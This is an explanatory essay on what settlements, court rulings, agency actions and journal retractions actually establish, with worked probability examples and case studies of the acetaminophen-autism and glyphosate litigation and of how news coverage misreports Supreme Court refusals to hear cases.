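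Suppose instead that the claim is weak, with p = 0.1, D = $1,000,000 and costs of $150,000 on each side. The owner faces expected damages of $100,000 plus $150,000 in costs, so can rationally pay up to $250,000 despite a 90% chance of winning. The residents' minimum is $100,000 − $150,000, or −$50,000, which means they would lose money on average by going to trial. An owner who knew this could refuse to pay and wait for them to give up. But the owner may not know it, and finding out costs money. The threat of trial is also more credible if the residents' lawyer works for a share of any winnings, because the residents then don't bear most of the cost.

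### How far an outcome should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an outcome should change a reader's estimate of the probability that a claim is valid. It combines the reader's starting estimate with how often valid and invalid claims produce that outcome. Suppose the reader starts at 30%, and that 70% of valid claims and 60% of invalid ones settle. (The inputs in this paragraph and the next are illustrative.) Out of 100 such claims, 21 of the 30 valid ones and 42 of the 70 invalid ones settle. So 21 of the 63 settled claims are valid, which is about 33%, and a settlement should raise the reader's estimate by only about three points.

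A verdict for the plaintiff is stronger evidence that the claim is valid. If juries return one for 80% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones, the same arithmetic gives 24 valid claims out of 38, or about 63%. A dismissal for lack of standing leaves the estimate at 30% if judges are equally likely to dismiss valid and invalid claims on that ground. That assumption fails when the same fact defeats both standing and the claim. For example, a finding that the residents drink from a different well also undermines their claim to have been poisoned.

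Medical malpractice is a good field for checking such numbers because insurers keep files on the claims they settle. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judge whether a medical error had injured the patient. Among claims where the patient was injured, 73% of those involving error ended in a payment, compared with 28% of those without error. Nearly all payments were made out of court. The table applies these figures to the same 30% starting belief, counting a claim as valid if the reviewers found an error.

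| Outcome | Share of valid claims | Share of invalid claims | Belief moves from 30% to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement (illustrative) | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| Plaintiff's verdict (illustrative) | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Standing dismissal (illustrative) | Same | Same | 30% |
| Malpractice claim ended out of court | 90% | 77% | 33% |
| Malpractice claim ended with a payment | 73% | 28% | 53% |
| Malpractice claim ended with no payment | 27% | 72% | 14% |
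| Malpractice claim reached trial and the patient won | 4% | 2% | 47% |

Knowing only that a malpractice claim ended out of court barely changes the probability that it involved error, much as in the invented example. Knowing whether money changed hands changes it a lot. More surprisingly, a verdict changes it slightly less than a payment does. At trial, patients won 43% of the claims involving error and only 9% of the others, which is strong evidence taken alone. But claims without error were more than twice as likely to reach trial, which offsets much of that evidence. The illustrative 63% did not account for this difference.

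The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgement, and what they counted as error is not the same as legal negligence. The 30% starting point is only for comparison. In the actual sample, 63% of all claims and 82% of paid claims involved error.

### Which disputes reach trial

If both sides agree on p, the range always contains a deal, so in this model a case goes to trial only if they disagree. George Priest and Benjamin Klein built their 1984 theory of litigation on this point. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* states that a case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of p exceeds the defendant's by more than the costs saved by settling, divided by the damages. In the well case that is $300,000 / $1,000,000, so the residents' estimate would have to exceed the owner's by more than 30 percentage points. The condition assumes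 that neither side minds risk, that both have the same amount at stake, and, least plausibly, that people who could make a deal always do.

Priest and Klein placed each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. Each side misjudges the position somewhat, and small errors matter a great deal near the standard. A plaintiff who thinks the case is exactly at the standard puts the chance of winning at 50%, while a defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts it at 16%. That 34-point gap is enough for a trial in the well case. In a hopeless case, the same misjudgement produces estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle. Tried cases therefore tend to be close ones, and their verdicts are a poor guide to the claims that settled.

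The theory is best known for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this, and nearly all the studies they review that test for a 50% rate find a different one. Eisenberg presents figures for 1,672 federal employment discrimination cases, of which 58% settled and 100 reached trial. Plaintiffs won 32 of those trials. The broader claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better.

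A settlement has no fixed weight as evidence, though, because the cases that settle can be stronger or weaker than those that go to trial. When defendants know more than plaintiffs about what happened, those who did wrong have more reason to settle, and those who go to trial are more often innocent. The malpractice figures fit that pattern. Klerman found the reverse in private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled, which allows a direct comparison. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had, so a settlement there was evidence of innocence. Helland, Klerman and Lee studied New York City cases and found hardly any difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

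### Size, timing and admissions

Some research has suggested that settlements carry almost no information about the merits. Janet Cooper Alexander argued in "Do the Merits Matter?" (1991) that the securities class actions she studied settled for about a quarter of the potential damages, regardless of their apparent strength. A 1996 finding from the Harvard Medical Practice Study suggested the same about malpractice settlements. *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* calls that finding the strongest empirical support for the view that innocent doctors routinely pay, but says two decades of other studies contradict it. A review from the Cato Institute puts settlement rates at roughly 40–65% for toss-up malpractice claims and 85–90% for claims with strong evidence of negligence. The malpractice evidence now favours the view that the merits affect settlements, but it doesn't show that Alexander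 was wrong about securities suits, where the stakes and the lawyers' incentives are different.

The amount paid is often the most useful detail. A defendant who pays a sum S must believe that S is no more than pD + c_d, so p ≥ (S − c_d)/D. In the well case, an owner who was certain of winning could still pay $150,000 to avoid the cost of a trial. A payment of $700,000 would imply that the owner put the chance of losing at 55% or more, though the owner could be mistaken.

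The estimate also depends on what the owner stood to lose. If a verdict would have cost another $1,000,000 in lost business, the same $700,000 implies a chance of only about 28%. In the malpractice sample, Studdert and colleagues found that paid claims averaged $521,560 when they involved error and $313,205 when they did not. The difference is substantial, but a reader who saw only a $300,000 payment could easily guess wrong about whether the claim involved error.

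The timing of a settlement matters because the owner's remaining defense costs, c_d, shrink as a case goes on. At the outset the owner can save $150,000 by settling, so a payment of that size is no evidence of how likely the owner thought a loss was. Just before trial, with perhaps $20,000 left to spend, the same payment implies that the owner saw at least a 13% chance of losing. A settlement soon after a ruling can also reflect that ruling. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) cites earlier research showing that many federal cases settle shortly after a judge refuses to dismiss them or to grant summary judgment.

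Unlike a payment, an admission is evidence about the conduct itself. If the owner signs a statement that the factory dumped solvent upstream of the well, a reader should give that statement much more weight than the settlement cheque, particularly since other neighbours may be able to use it in their own suits. That risk also makes such admissions uncommon.

### What the docket leaves out

A reader often can't tell from the court record that a case settled. The parties sign a private agreement, the plaintiff files a voluntary dismissal, and the docket (the court's public list of filings) shows a dismissal like any other. Anyone compiling statistics from dockets then has to decide how to classify the case.

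Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, trained a model to forecast how lawsuits would end, using 102,721 federal and state cases. A language model read each filing and recorded any final disposition. The researchers counted a case as finished if it had a judgment, a dismissal with prejudice or a recorded settlement, and they coded dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. They acknowledge that this counts a privately settled case as a plaintiff loss when the docket shows only the dismissal. In their data, 44% of cases are coded as losses, 22% as wins and 34% as settlements.

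They contrast that 34% with the settlement rate of about two-thirds that Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated in 2009 for two federal districts, and attribute the difference to how court records show settlements. If two-thirds of the cases in the 2026 sample had settled, and the recorded wins were all correct, about three-quarters of the recorded losses would be settlements. The true share is unknown, because the 2026 sample includes state courts and a different mix of cases. Even so, a user who asked a system built on these labels how often plaintiffs lose would get a badly inflated figure, since many of the plaintiffs recorded as losing may have received money in a settlement.

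The official statistics have a similar problem. The federal courts' Integrated Database, which researchers commonly use to study settlement, gives each case a single disposition code. It has separate codes for "settled", "voluntarily" dismissed and judgment by "consent", and a case in which the parties settle and then file a voluntary dismissal could fit either of the first two. A single code also hides partial settlements, as when the residents settle with the factory's waste contractor but keep suing the owner.

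Alexander and colleagues trained models on 11 million docket entries to find resolutions that the parties had reached themselves. They found one in about 57% of federal cases, including cases that were only partly resolved this way. Almost 40,000 of these resolutions were missing from the database. They explain that the familiar claim that 95% of cases settle came from studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of filings and called the rest settlements. That method counts a case as settled even if a judge dismissed it.

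How outcomes are coded also matters for research on AI. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied federal complaints from people suing without a lawyer. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints whose text showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others, and Cohen-Sasson treats the higher rate as a worse result. That may well be right, since the flagged complaints also tended to end at earlier stages and had no better win rate. But the case outcomes come from the Integrated Database, which lists "settled" under "Dismissals", so a dismissal rate from that source measures failure only if it excludes settled cases.

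### Settling without admitting or denying

Most private settlements contain a clause stating that the defendant admits no wrongdoing. Defendants ask for this clause whether or not they did what the plaintiff alleges, so it is very little evidence of whether they did it. Rule 408(a) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence similarly keeps settlements and settlement offers from being used as admissions of fault, because people would be less willing to settle if a jury could later treat an offer as a confession.

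Government agencies settle too, often through a *consent decree* or consent judgment, an agreement that a judge approves and the court can enforce as an order. The public record then contains a judgment against the defendant, perhaps with a penalty and an injunction, although nobody has tested the allegations. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and the bank Citigroup. He objected that without proven or admitted facts he could not judge whether the settlement was fair. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2014 that a judge may not require the SEC to establish the truth of its allegations before approving a consent decree. In such a case, "judgment entered against Citigroup" does not mean that a court found fraud.

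For more than fifty years the SEC also restricted what settling defendants could say. Under a policy it adopted in 1972, Rule 202.5(e), it would not settle a case involving a sanction unless the defendant agreed not to deny the allegations publicly. It wanted to avoid the impression that a court was punishing someone for conduct that had never happened. Most defendants did not have to admit the allegations either, hence the stock phrase "without admitting or denying". The typical agreement also barred statements "creating the impression that the complaint is without factual basis". Defendants could still dispute the facts when testifying, or in lawsuits that did not involve the SEC.

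The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), dated 18 May, repealed that policy with effect from 21 May. The SEC also promised not to enforce the no-deny clauses in existing settlements, which makes the repeal retroactive in effect, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) points out. A company can now settle with the SEC and publicly dispute the allegations. The SEC can still settle with defendants who admit nothing, or negotiate for admissions. It may also continue to restrict denials by defendants who have pleaded guilty or been convicted in a related criminal case.

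The SEC defended the repeal on practical grounds. It said that when a defendant broke the promise, it could only ask for the case to be reopened, and it knew of no time it had done so. It also said that social media had blurred the line between public and private statements, that most other federal agencies, including the Justice Department, had no such rule, and that the rule prevented settlements with defendants who refused to give up their right to deny the allegations. The SEC did not adopt critics' argument that the policy was a gag on free speech. The Second and Ninth Circuits had upheld the policy, though the Ninth warned that particular agreements might go too far, and two Fifth Circuit judges had questioned whether it was constitutional.

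The date of a settlement therefore affects how to interpret the defendant's later statements or silence. If a company settled in 2019 and kept quiet, that was not a sign of guilt, because its contract required silence. A company that settles now can call the allegations baseless without giving anything up, so its denial is weak evidence of innocence. An AI model that learned the old policy against denials from its training text could wrongly tell a user that a company settling now cannot legally deny the charges, or that the SEC must have accepted its denial.

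The SEC's decision to sue is some evidence of a violation, because the agency says it brings cases only after an investigation indicates one. But that is the accuser's own assessment, and by settling, the SEC gives up the chance to have a court confirm it.

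## What regulatory decisions and scientific corrections establish

People mistake several agency actions for verdicts, including the SEC's decision to sue. An agency may open a file, send a warning, make an accusation, drop the matter or reach a decision, and either side can describe any of these as what "the regulator found". The five questions about court rulings also apply to agencies and to scientific journals, which can correct or withdraw a paper without deciding whether its result was right.

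### From an open file to a final order

A regulator's decision to investigate a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a "Tracked Safety Issue" on the use during pregnancy of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. According to the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), the FDA has reviewed the research periodically since then. Each time it noted that some studies associate the drug with developmental problems in children, but that weak studies and inconsistent results kept it from determining whether the drug causes them. For years, it was true that the FDA was looking into Tylenol, but knowing this would have told a pregnant woman almost nothing about whether to take it.

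In a warning letter, FDA officials tell a company which rules they think it has broken and ask for a reply, usually within 15 working days. The agency's procedures manual describes these letters as "informal and advisory". In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that makers of ear candles could not challenge their warning letters in court because the FDA had not yet made a final decision.

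The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can issue a complaint, or formal accusation, when its commissioners have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. An administrative law judge then hears evidence from both sides, and the loser can appeal to the commissioners, who approved the complaint. Their final order is a merits finding. A company can ask a federal appeals court to overturn it, but the court accepts the commissioners' findings of fact if enough evidence supports them, even if the judges would have weighed that evidence differently.

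Agencies also close files without deciding whether anyone broke the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work, may do so because a worker complained too late, because the employer is too small for the law to cover, or because its staff don't expect more investigation to be worthwhile. In its standard notice, the EEOC says it makes no determination about whether further investigation would establish a violation, and adds, "This does not mean the claims have no merit." It also says it is not certifying that the employer complied with the law. The worker then usually has 90 days to sue. An employer can truthfully announce that the EEOC dismissed the charge, but claiming that the EEOC cleared the company would contradict the notice.

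If the EEOC finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it has given an opinion on the merits, but it cannot order a private employer to pay. It must try to negotiate, and if that fails, it or the worker can go to court, where a judge or jury decides the case afresh. Agency cases can also end in settlements without an admission, and those settlements have the same limits as the SEC's.

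| Step | Who decides | Which question | On what record | Under what standard | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | Agency staff | Is this worth examining? | A complaint or early data | Usually low | None on the claim |
| FDA warning letter | FDA officials | Does the company appear to have broken a rule? | An inspection or a review of its labels | The officials' own view | The company must respond or risk enforcement |
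| FTC complaint | Commissioners | Is there enough to accuse the company? | The investigators' file | Reason to believe | A case begins |
| EEOC file closed | EEOC staff | Should the EEOC continue? | Whatever staff have gathered | Staff judgement | The worker may sue |
| FTC final order | Commissioners | Did the company break the law? | Evidence from both sides | More likely than not | Binding, subject to court review |

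### What an approval covers

"FDA approved" means something narrower than most people think. The FDA approves a new drug only if it finds substantial evidence that the drug works for the use on its label and concludes that the benefits of that use outweigh the risks. Most medical devices that need FDA review go through *clearance* instead, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the new device may be mediocre if the older one was. Under FDA regulations, it is misleading for a company to suggest that clearance amounts to official approval.

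An emergency use authorization requires less evidence than an approval and does not establish that a product works. During a declared emergency, the FDA may authorize a product that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. In March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorization in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

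Companies sell over-the-counter acetaminophen under an FDA *monograph*, a rulebook for a whole class of medicines. Those that follow it do not have to submit their labels for approval, as the Second Circuit explains. So it would be wrong to argue that the FDA approved Tylenol's label and must therefore have rejected an autism warning.

Before a company can sell a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve the label and conclude that it contains every warning necessary to protect health. But under the statute, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on weighing the harm against the economic, social and environmental benefits of using the pesticide, so the EPA can register a product that carries some risk. Registration also does not show that the product works. In the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the majority points out that the EPA reviews safety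 claims at registration but not claims about effectiveness.

That case concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, on which two public bodies appear to contradict each other. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. IARC's finding is a *hazard classification*, which rates how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, whereas a *risk estimate* gives the chance of harm at a particular exposure. IARC puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco smoking because it considers the evidence convincing for both, though smoking kills far more people.

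Estimating the risk from a hazard requires knowing the dose, the size of the effect at that dose and how common the disease is without exposure. If 2% of people develop a cancer in their lifetime and heavy exposure raises that risk by 40%, the risk for heavily exposed people is 2.8%. Someone who sprays a garden path twice a year may face an increase too small to measure.

IARC and the EPA answered partly different questions about glyphosate, since the EPA in 2017 tied its conclusion to the doses relevant to human health. But they also disagreed about the evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies, while the EPA also used unpublished studies that companies had submitted, and IARC considered the animal evidence of cancer sufficient when the EPA did not. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit vacated the human-health part of the EPA's 2020 decision because the evidence did not adequately support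 the agency's conclusion on cancer. The court did not find that glyphosate causes cancer.

### Corrections, retractions and misconduct findings

A scientific journal issues a *correction* to repair part of a paper whose main findings the editors still consider sound. It issues an *expression of concern* to warn readers about doubts the editors have not resolved, often while a university investigates. A *retraction* withdraws the paper, so nobody should rely on it as evidence. Old copies stay online, though, and AI models may still repeat the paper's findings.

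Many journals follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advise editors to retract a paper when its findings are unreliable, whether because of fabrication or an honest mistake. The guidelines also advise retraction for plagiarism, unethical research or compromised peer review. Some of these reasons have little to do with whether the result is true, since a plagiarised measurement, for example, may be accurate.

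Still, a retraction is a reason for suspicion. In a 2012 study of 2,047 retracted biomedical papers, Fang, Steen and Casadevall attributed 67% of the retractions to misconduct, in which they included plagiarism and duplicate publication. Fraud or suspected fraud accounted for 43% of all the retractions, and error for 21%. A retraction alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that there was fraud, but the retraction notice will often give the reason.

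Journals have retracted papers on both sides of the dispute over Roundup's safety. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported tumours in rats that had consumed Roundup or genetically modified maize. *Food and Chemical Toxicology* retracted the paper the next year. Its editor found no evidence of fraud, but considered the results inconclusive because the groups were small and that strain of rat often develops tumours anyway. Another journal republished the paper in 2014. In 2025 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had found no cancer risk from glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. The editor's concerns included the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies and evidence from lawsuits that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit. Neither retraction shows whether glyphosate causes cancer.

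A misconduct finding is about a person's behaviour. Under the US rules for federally funded health research, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and an institution must find that it more likely than not occurred. The definition excludes honest error, so a finding of no misconduct does not establish that the work was sound. In 2023 a panel investigating papers by Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then president of Stanford University, concluded that he had not personally committed misconduct. It also found that other people had manipulated data in several papers he had co-written, and he agreed to retract three. The headline "Investigation clears Stanford president" would have been a defensible description of his conduct, but it would have badly misled readers deciding whether to cite the papers.

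A failed replication, in which other scientists repeat a study and get a different result, is not an official outcome. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. This gap is strong evidence of a problem in the field but weaker evidence about any one study. Even if an effect is real, a replication with the usual 80% chance of detecting it will miss it one time in five. The original result may also have been a fluke, or the two teams may have tested different kinds of people.

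### When a study finds "no significant link"

"Not statistically significant" can mean that a study found no effect or that it was too small to tell, though people often assume the first. The confidence interval shows which of the two applies.

A *risk ratio* compares how often a condition occurs in exposed and unexposed people, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method that would capture the true ratio in 95% of repeated studies if nothing biased them. Loosely, it is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, researchers call the result non-significant.

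Two studies of acetaminophen use in pregnancy produced very different estimates. Baker and colleagues (2020) measured traces of the drug in newborns' first stools and found an odds ratio of 2.43 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with a wide confidence interval. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) followed nearly 2.5 million Swedish children and compared siblings whose mother had used the drug in one pregnancy but not another. They found a hazard ratio of 0.98 for autism, which can be read in much the same way as an odds ratio. The table also includes a hypothetical small study and the pooled result of six like it.

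| Study | Estimate | 95% interval | True effects that fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, ADHD | 2.43 | 1.41–4.21 | Anything from a 41% increase to a fourfold one |
| Small study (illustrative) | 1.20 | 0.80–1.80 | A 20% decrease, no effect or an 80% increase |
| Six such studies pooled (illustrative) | 1.20 | 1.02–1.42 | A 2% to 42% increase |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, autism, siblings | 0.98 | 0.93–1.04 | A 7% decrease to a 4% increase |

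The invented study and the Swedish one both had non-significant results, but the invented study rules out almost nothing. The Swedish study is good evidence against any large effect, though it could not exclude an increase of 2 or 3%.

Counting significant studies is a mistake because six studies that are each non-significant can give a significant result when pooled. Researchers work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error in the small study is (ln 1.80 − ln 0.80) / 3.92, or about 0.207. Combining six equal studies divides that by √6, giving 0.084, which narrows the confidence interval enough to exclude 1. But pooling reduces only random error. If parents with a genetic tendency towards ADHD also take more painkillers, all six studies will share that bias, and the pooled estimate will be precise but wrong. In the full Swedish population, acetaminophen was associated with a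 small but significant 5% increase in autism, but the association disappeared when the researchers compared siblings.

### Acetaminophen and autism in court

These statistical questions reached the courts when hundreds of families sued Tylenol's maker and several retailers, alleging that the drug had caused their children's autism or ADHD and that the label should have warned them. The federal cases went to Judge Denise Cote in New York. The parties agreed to start with *general causation* (whether the drug can cause these conditions at all) and consider later whether it had caused them in any particular child.

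Proving general causation requires expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can admit an expert's opinion only if the side offering it shows that the opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of reliable methods. On 18 December 2023, in *In re Acetaminophen* (2023), Cote excluded all five of the families' experts. The families then had no admissible evidence of general causation, which they had to prove, so Cote entered final judgment for the defendants in February 2024. The ruling ended about 550 cases, by the appeals court's count. In July 2024 Cote also excluded a sixth expert, whom a later group of families had hired.

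The judge went through the studies one by one and concluded that the experts had cherry-picked among them. She did not find that the drug is safe. The defendants did not have to prove anything about its safety, and no jury heard the case. Winston & Strawn, a law firm that represented some of the defendants, quotes her in *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping* as writing that "there is no generally accepted scientific conclusion" that the drug causes either condition. That describes what scientists have agreed on, and she wrote it while deciding what a jury could hear. The headline of the ABC News story by Wetsman, Benadjaoud and colleagues (2023), *Federal judge says research can't be used to link acetaminophen to autism, ADHD*, presented a ruling about particular witnesses as one about research.

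On 13 July 2026 the Second Circuit vacated the judgments. It held that Cote should have admitted three of the five experts, including Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, but could exclude the other two. Its central point was that the families had to show that their experts were reliable, not that they were correct. Baccarelli had used the Bradford Hill criteria, considerations such as consistency, strength and dose response that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. Cote faulted him because none of the studies had recorded the actual doses women took. The appeals judges replied that researchers in the field use days of use instead because it is the best information they have. Cote also objected that only one of six studies in a pooled analysis of autism was significant by itself. The judges answered that combining such studies is the whole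 purpose of pooling.

They upheld the exclusion of two experts, which shows that the admissibility standard still keeps some testimony out. One expert, Stan Louie, testified that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days doubles the risk. The studies he cited compared women who took it for more than about 28 days with women who took none. Their average may include women who took it for 200 days, so it does not show that the risk doubles at day 28. The other expert, Robert Cabrera, applied the Bradford Hill criteria without explaining how much weight he gave each one.

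Drug & Device Law's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), which takes the defence lawyers' side, calls the ruling "really misguided" and stresses that a 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to make clear that the party offering an expert must prove reliability. The appeals judges agreed that courts must take a "hard look" at how experts apply their methods, but said a court could not exclude testimony because it found the other side more persuasive. They admitted that this distinction is "easier said than done". The disagreement is mostly about whether a judge or a jury should choose between competing readings of uncertain evidence, so someone could side with either court without changing their mind about Tylenol. The defendants asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that it had restricted the trial judge's "gatekeeping role" (Law360, *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ.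 Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits*). The court refused (Law360, *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*).

The cases are now back with Cote. The appeals court said it was not deciding whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD, or whether the families have enough evidence for a trial once the defendants' experts are taken into account. It suggested that Cote might invite both sides to address newer studies. Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026) dates the dismissal to December 2024, ten months after the main judgment, so the court's own records are a more reliable source for the timeline.

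Between the two rulings, in September 2025, President Trump and senior health officials suggested a link between acetaminophen and autism, and the FDA began the process of changing the drug's label. But Reed Smith's *There Is No Established Causation Between Acetaminophen and Autism* reports the FDA's position that nobody had established a causal relationship. The families' lawyers still sent the official statements to the appeals court. The judges wrote that the case was "not about positions taken by elected officials". The European Medicines Agency did not change its advice on using the drug in pregnancy.

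The best evidence currently leans against the drug causing autism. Besides the Swedish study, a 2026 review by D'Antonio and colleagues found no association with autism or ADHD in studies that compared siblings. A 2025 review that Baccarelli co-wrote counted 27 of 46 studies as reporting a positive association with developmental disorders, and recommended limiting use in pregnancy. But counting studies gives little protection against a bias that many of them share, so sibling comparisons are preferable. Baccarelli argued in the litigation that sibling comparisons can understate a real effect, and poor records of who took the drug make this worse, since many women buy it without a prescription. A small effect, or one limited to heavy use, remains possible. Untreated fever and pain in pregnancy also carry risks, so advice to avoid the drug isn't automatically the cautious choice.

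### Glyphosate in the Supreme Court

*Monsanto v. Durnell* is a different kind of ruling because the plaintiff had already won at trial. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State-Law Failure-to-Warn Claims*.

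Monsanto argued that federal law *preempts* the claim, meaning that it displaces the state law on which the claim depends. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a state jury's verdict that a label needed a warning counts as a state labelling requirement. Because federal law obliged Monsanto to use the label that the EPA had approved, which had no cancer warning, he concluded that the verdict required something different and was preempted. The Court's formal judgment, *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026), reverses the Missouri court and sends the case back there.

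The justices took away Durnell's award without deciding whether the jury was wrong about his cancer. Kavanaugh described the EPA's view of glyphosate at length and added that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union share it. The result would have been the same, though, if that view were wrong and glyphosate did cause lymphoma, so long as the EPA had approved the label without a warning. Ebner (2026), in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, therefore credits the Court with a judgement it did not make when he calls the decision "a significant victory for sound science".

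Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented on the law. She argued that Missouri's duty to warn adds nothing to federal requirements because it matches the federal ban on selling pesticides with inadequate warnings. She also argued that the majority had left Durnell "without a remedy". The majority responded by pointing to two other options, neither of which compensates someone who is already ill. People with new evidence can petition the EPA and challenge its response in court, and a state may still ban a pesticide outright.

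The practical effect is still large. Before the ruling, experts told NPR that a win for Monsanto could significantly narrow its liability in tens of thousands of cases, according to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. Claims that the product was defectively designed are separate, because the Supreme Court held in 2005 that they do not impose labelling requirements.

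Eighteen days after the ruling, the Second Circuit rejected the preemption argument that Tylenol's maker raised against a similar claim. FDA rules require a general pregnancy warning on acetaminophen but do not forbid a company to add a more specific one, whereas Monsanto needed the EPA's permission to add a cancer warning. The two companies got opposite results because their products fall under different labelling rules, so the results are not evidence of which product is more dangerous.

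Studies of people still conflict on whether glyphosate causes lymphoma. Zhang and colleagues pooled several for a 2019 analysis and estimated a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed, with a confidence interval of 13% to 75%. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 54,000 people who apply pesticides, reported in 2018 a 13% lower risk in its most exposed group, with a confidence interval from 36% lower to 20% higher. Taken alone, this statistically non-significant result fits poorly with a 41% increase, but the study could easily have missed a 15% increase.

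## How news reports and lay readers misread outcomes

Most people learn about the outcome of a dispute from the news, often from a headline alone, rather than from the Supreme Court opinion, EEOC notice or journal retraction notice itself. AI models draw on the same coverage when they answer questions about a case, so a reporter's mistake can reach people who never saw the report. Readers can also misunderstand an accurate report, for example by taking a settlement as a confession. The research on both problems is mostly American, and the research on journalists is mostly about the Supreme Court.

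### Refusals reported as rulings

The political scientists Elliot Slotnick and Jennifer Segal collected all 41 network evening news stories from 1989–90 about the Supreme Court's decisions on whether to hear a case. They coded what the Court had done, how the network presented it and how definitive the Court's action was. In *Supreme Court Decided Today or Did It* (1994), they concluded that the networks did "a credible job" when the Court agreed to hear a case, but that reports of refusals were much more problematic. Because some stories got refusals right, they were puzzled that the others did not.

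They found "extensive inaccuracies and ambiguities". That phrase covers vague stories as well as false ones, so we can't tell from it what share of viewers heard something untrue. The sample is also small and old, and it doesn't show how often newspapers or websites make the same mistake today. The people who dealt with the networks thought the problem was common. *The Supreme Court Decided Today …*, a chapter of Slotnick and Segal's 1998 book, quotes Toni House, the Court's public information officer, as wanting to "smack" the CBS anchor Dan Rather whenever he announced that the Court had "upheld" something.

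Some headlines report the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case as a decision on its merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Agrees* criticised a *Los Angeles Times* headline about a fantasy baseball dispute that ended "Supreme Court agrees", because declining to hear a case expresses no agreement with the lower court. Dorf (2009), in *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, cites a Fox News headline saying that the Court "Strikes Down Case From Man Claiming to Be Elvis Presley", when it had only declined to hear the case. Dorf is wary even of the accurate phrase "let stand", because lay readers may think the justices reviewed the lower court's ruling and upheld it. "Declined to hear" avoids that suggestion.

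Even specialists can misreport a refusal to hear a case. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear *Dershowitz v. CNN*, which challenged *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 precedent that protects news organisations from many libel suits. The National Constitution Center reported this refusal, correctly described in the article's first paragraph, under the headline *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent* (Bomboy, 2026). *Sullivan* remains the law, but the justices didn't reaffirm it and could still overrule it in a later case.

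The law professor Vikram Amar described three recurring errors in Verdict's *To All Journalists and Editors Who Write About the Supreme Court* (2024). Journalists treat a refusal or dismissal as a sign of what the justices think. When the Court rules that it lacks power to decide a dispute, they report the ruling as a decision on the dispute itself. Readers and reporters also often assume that the Court takes a case only when it thinks the lower court was wrong. The Court does reverse more often than it affirms, but it also takes cases because the question keeps coming up. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), for instance, it heard a challenge to a federal tax and affirmed the lower court's ruling upholding the tax.

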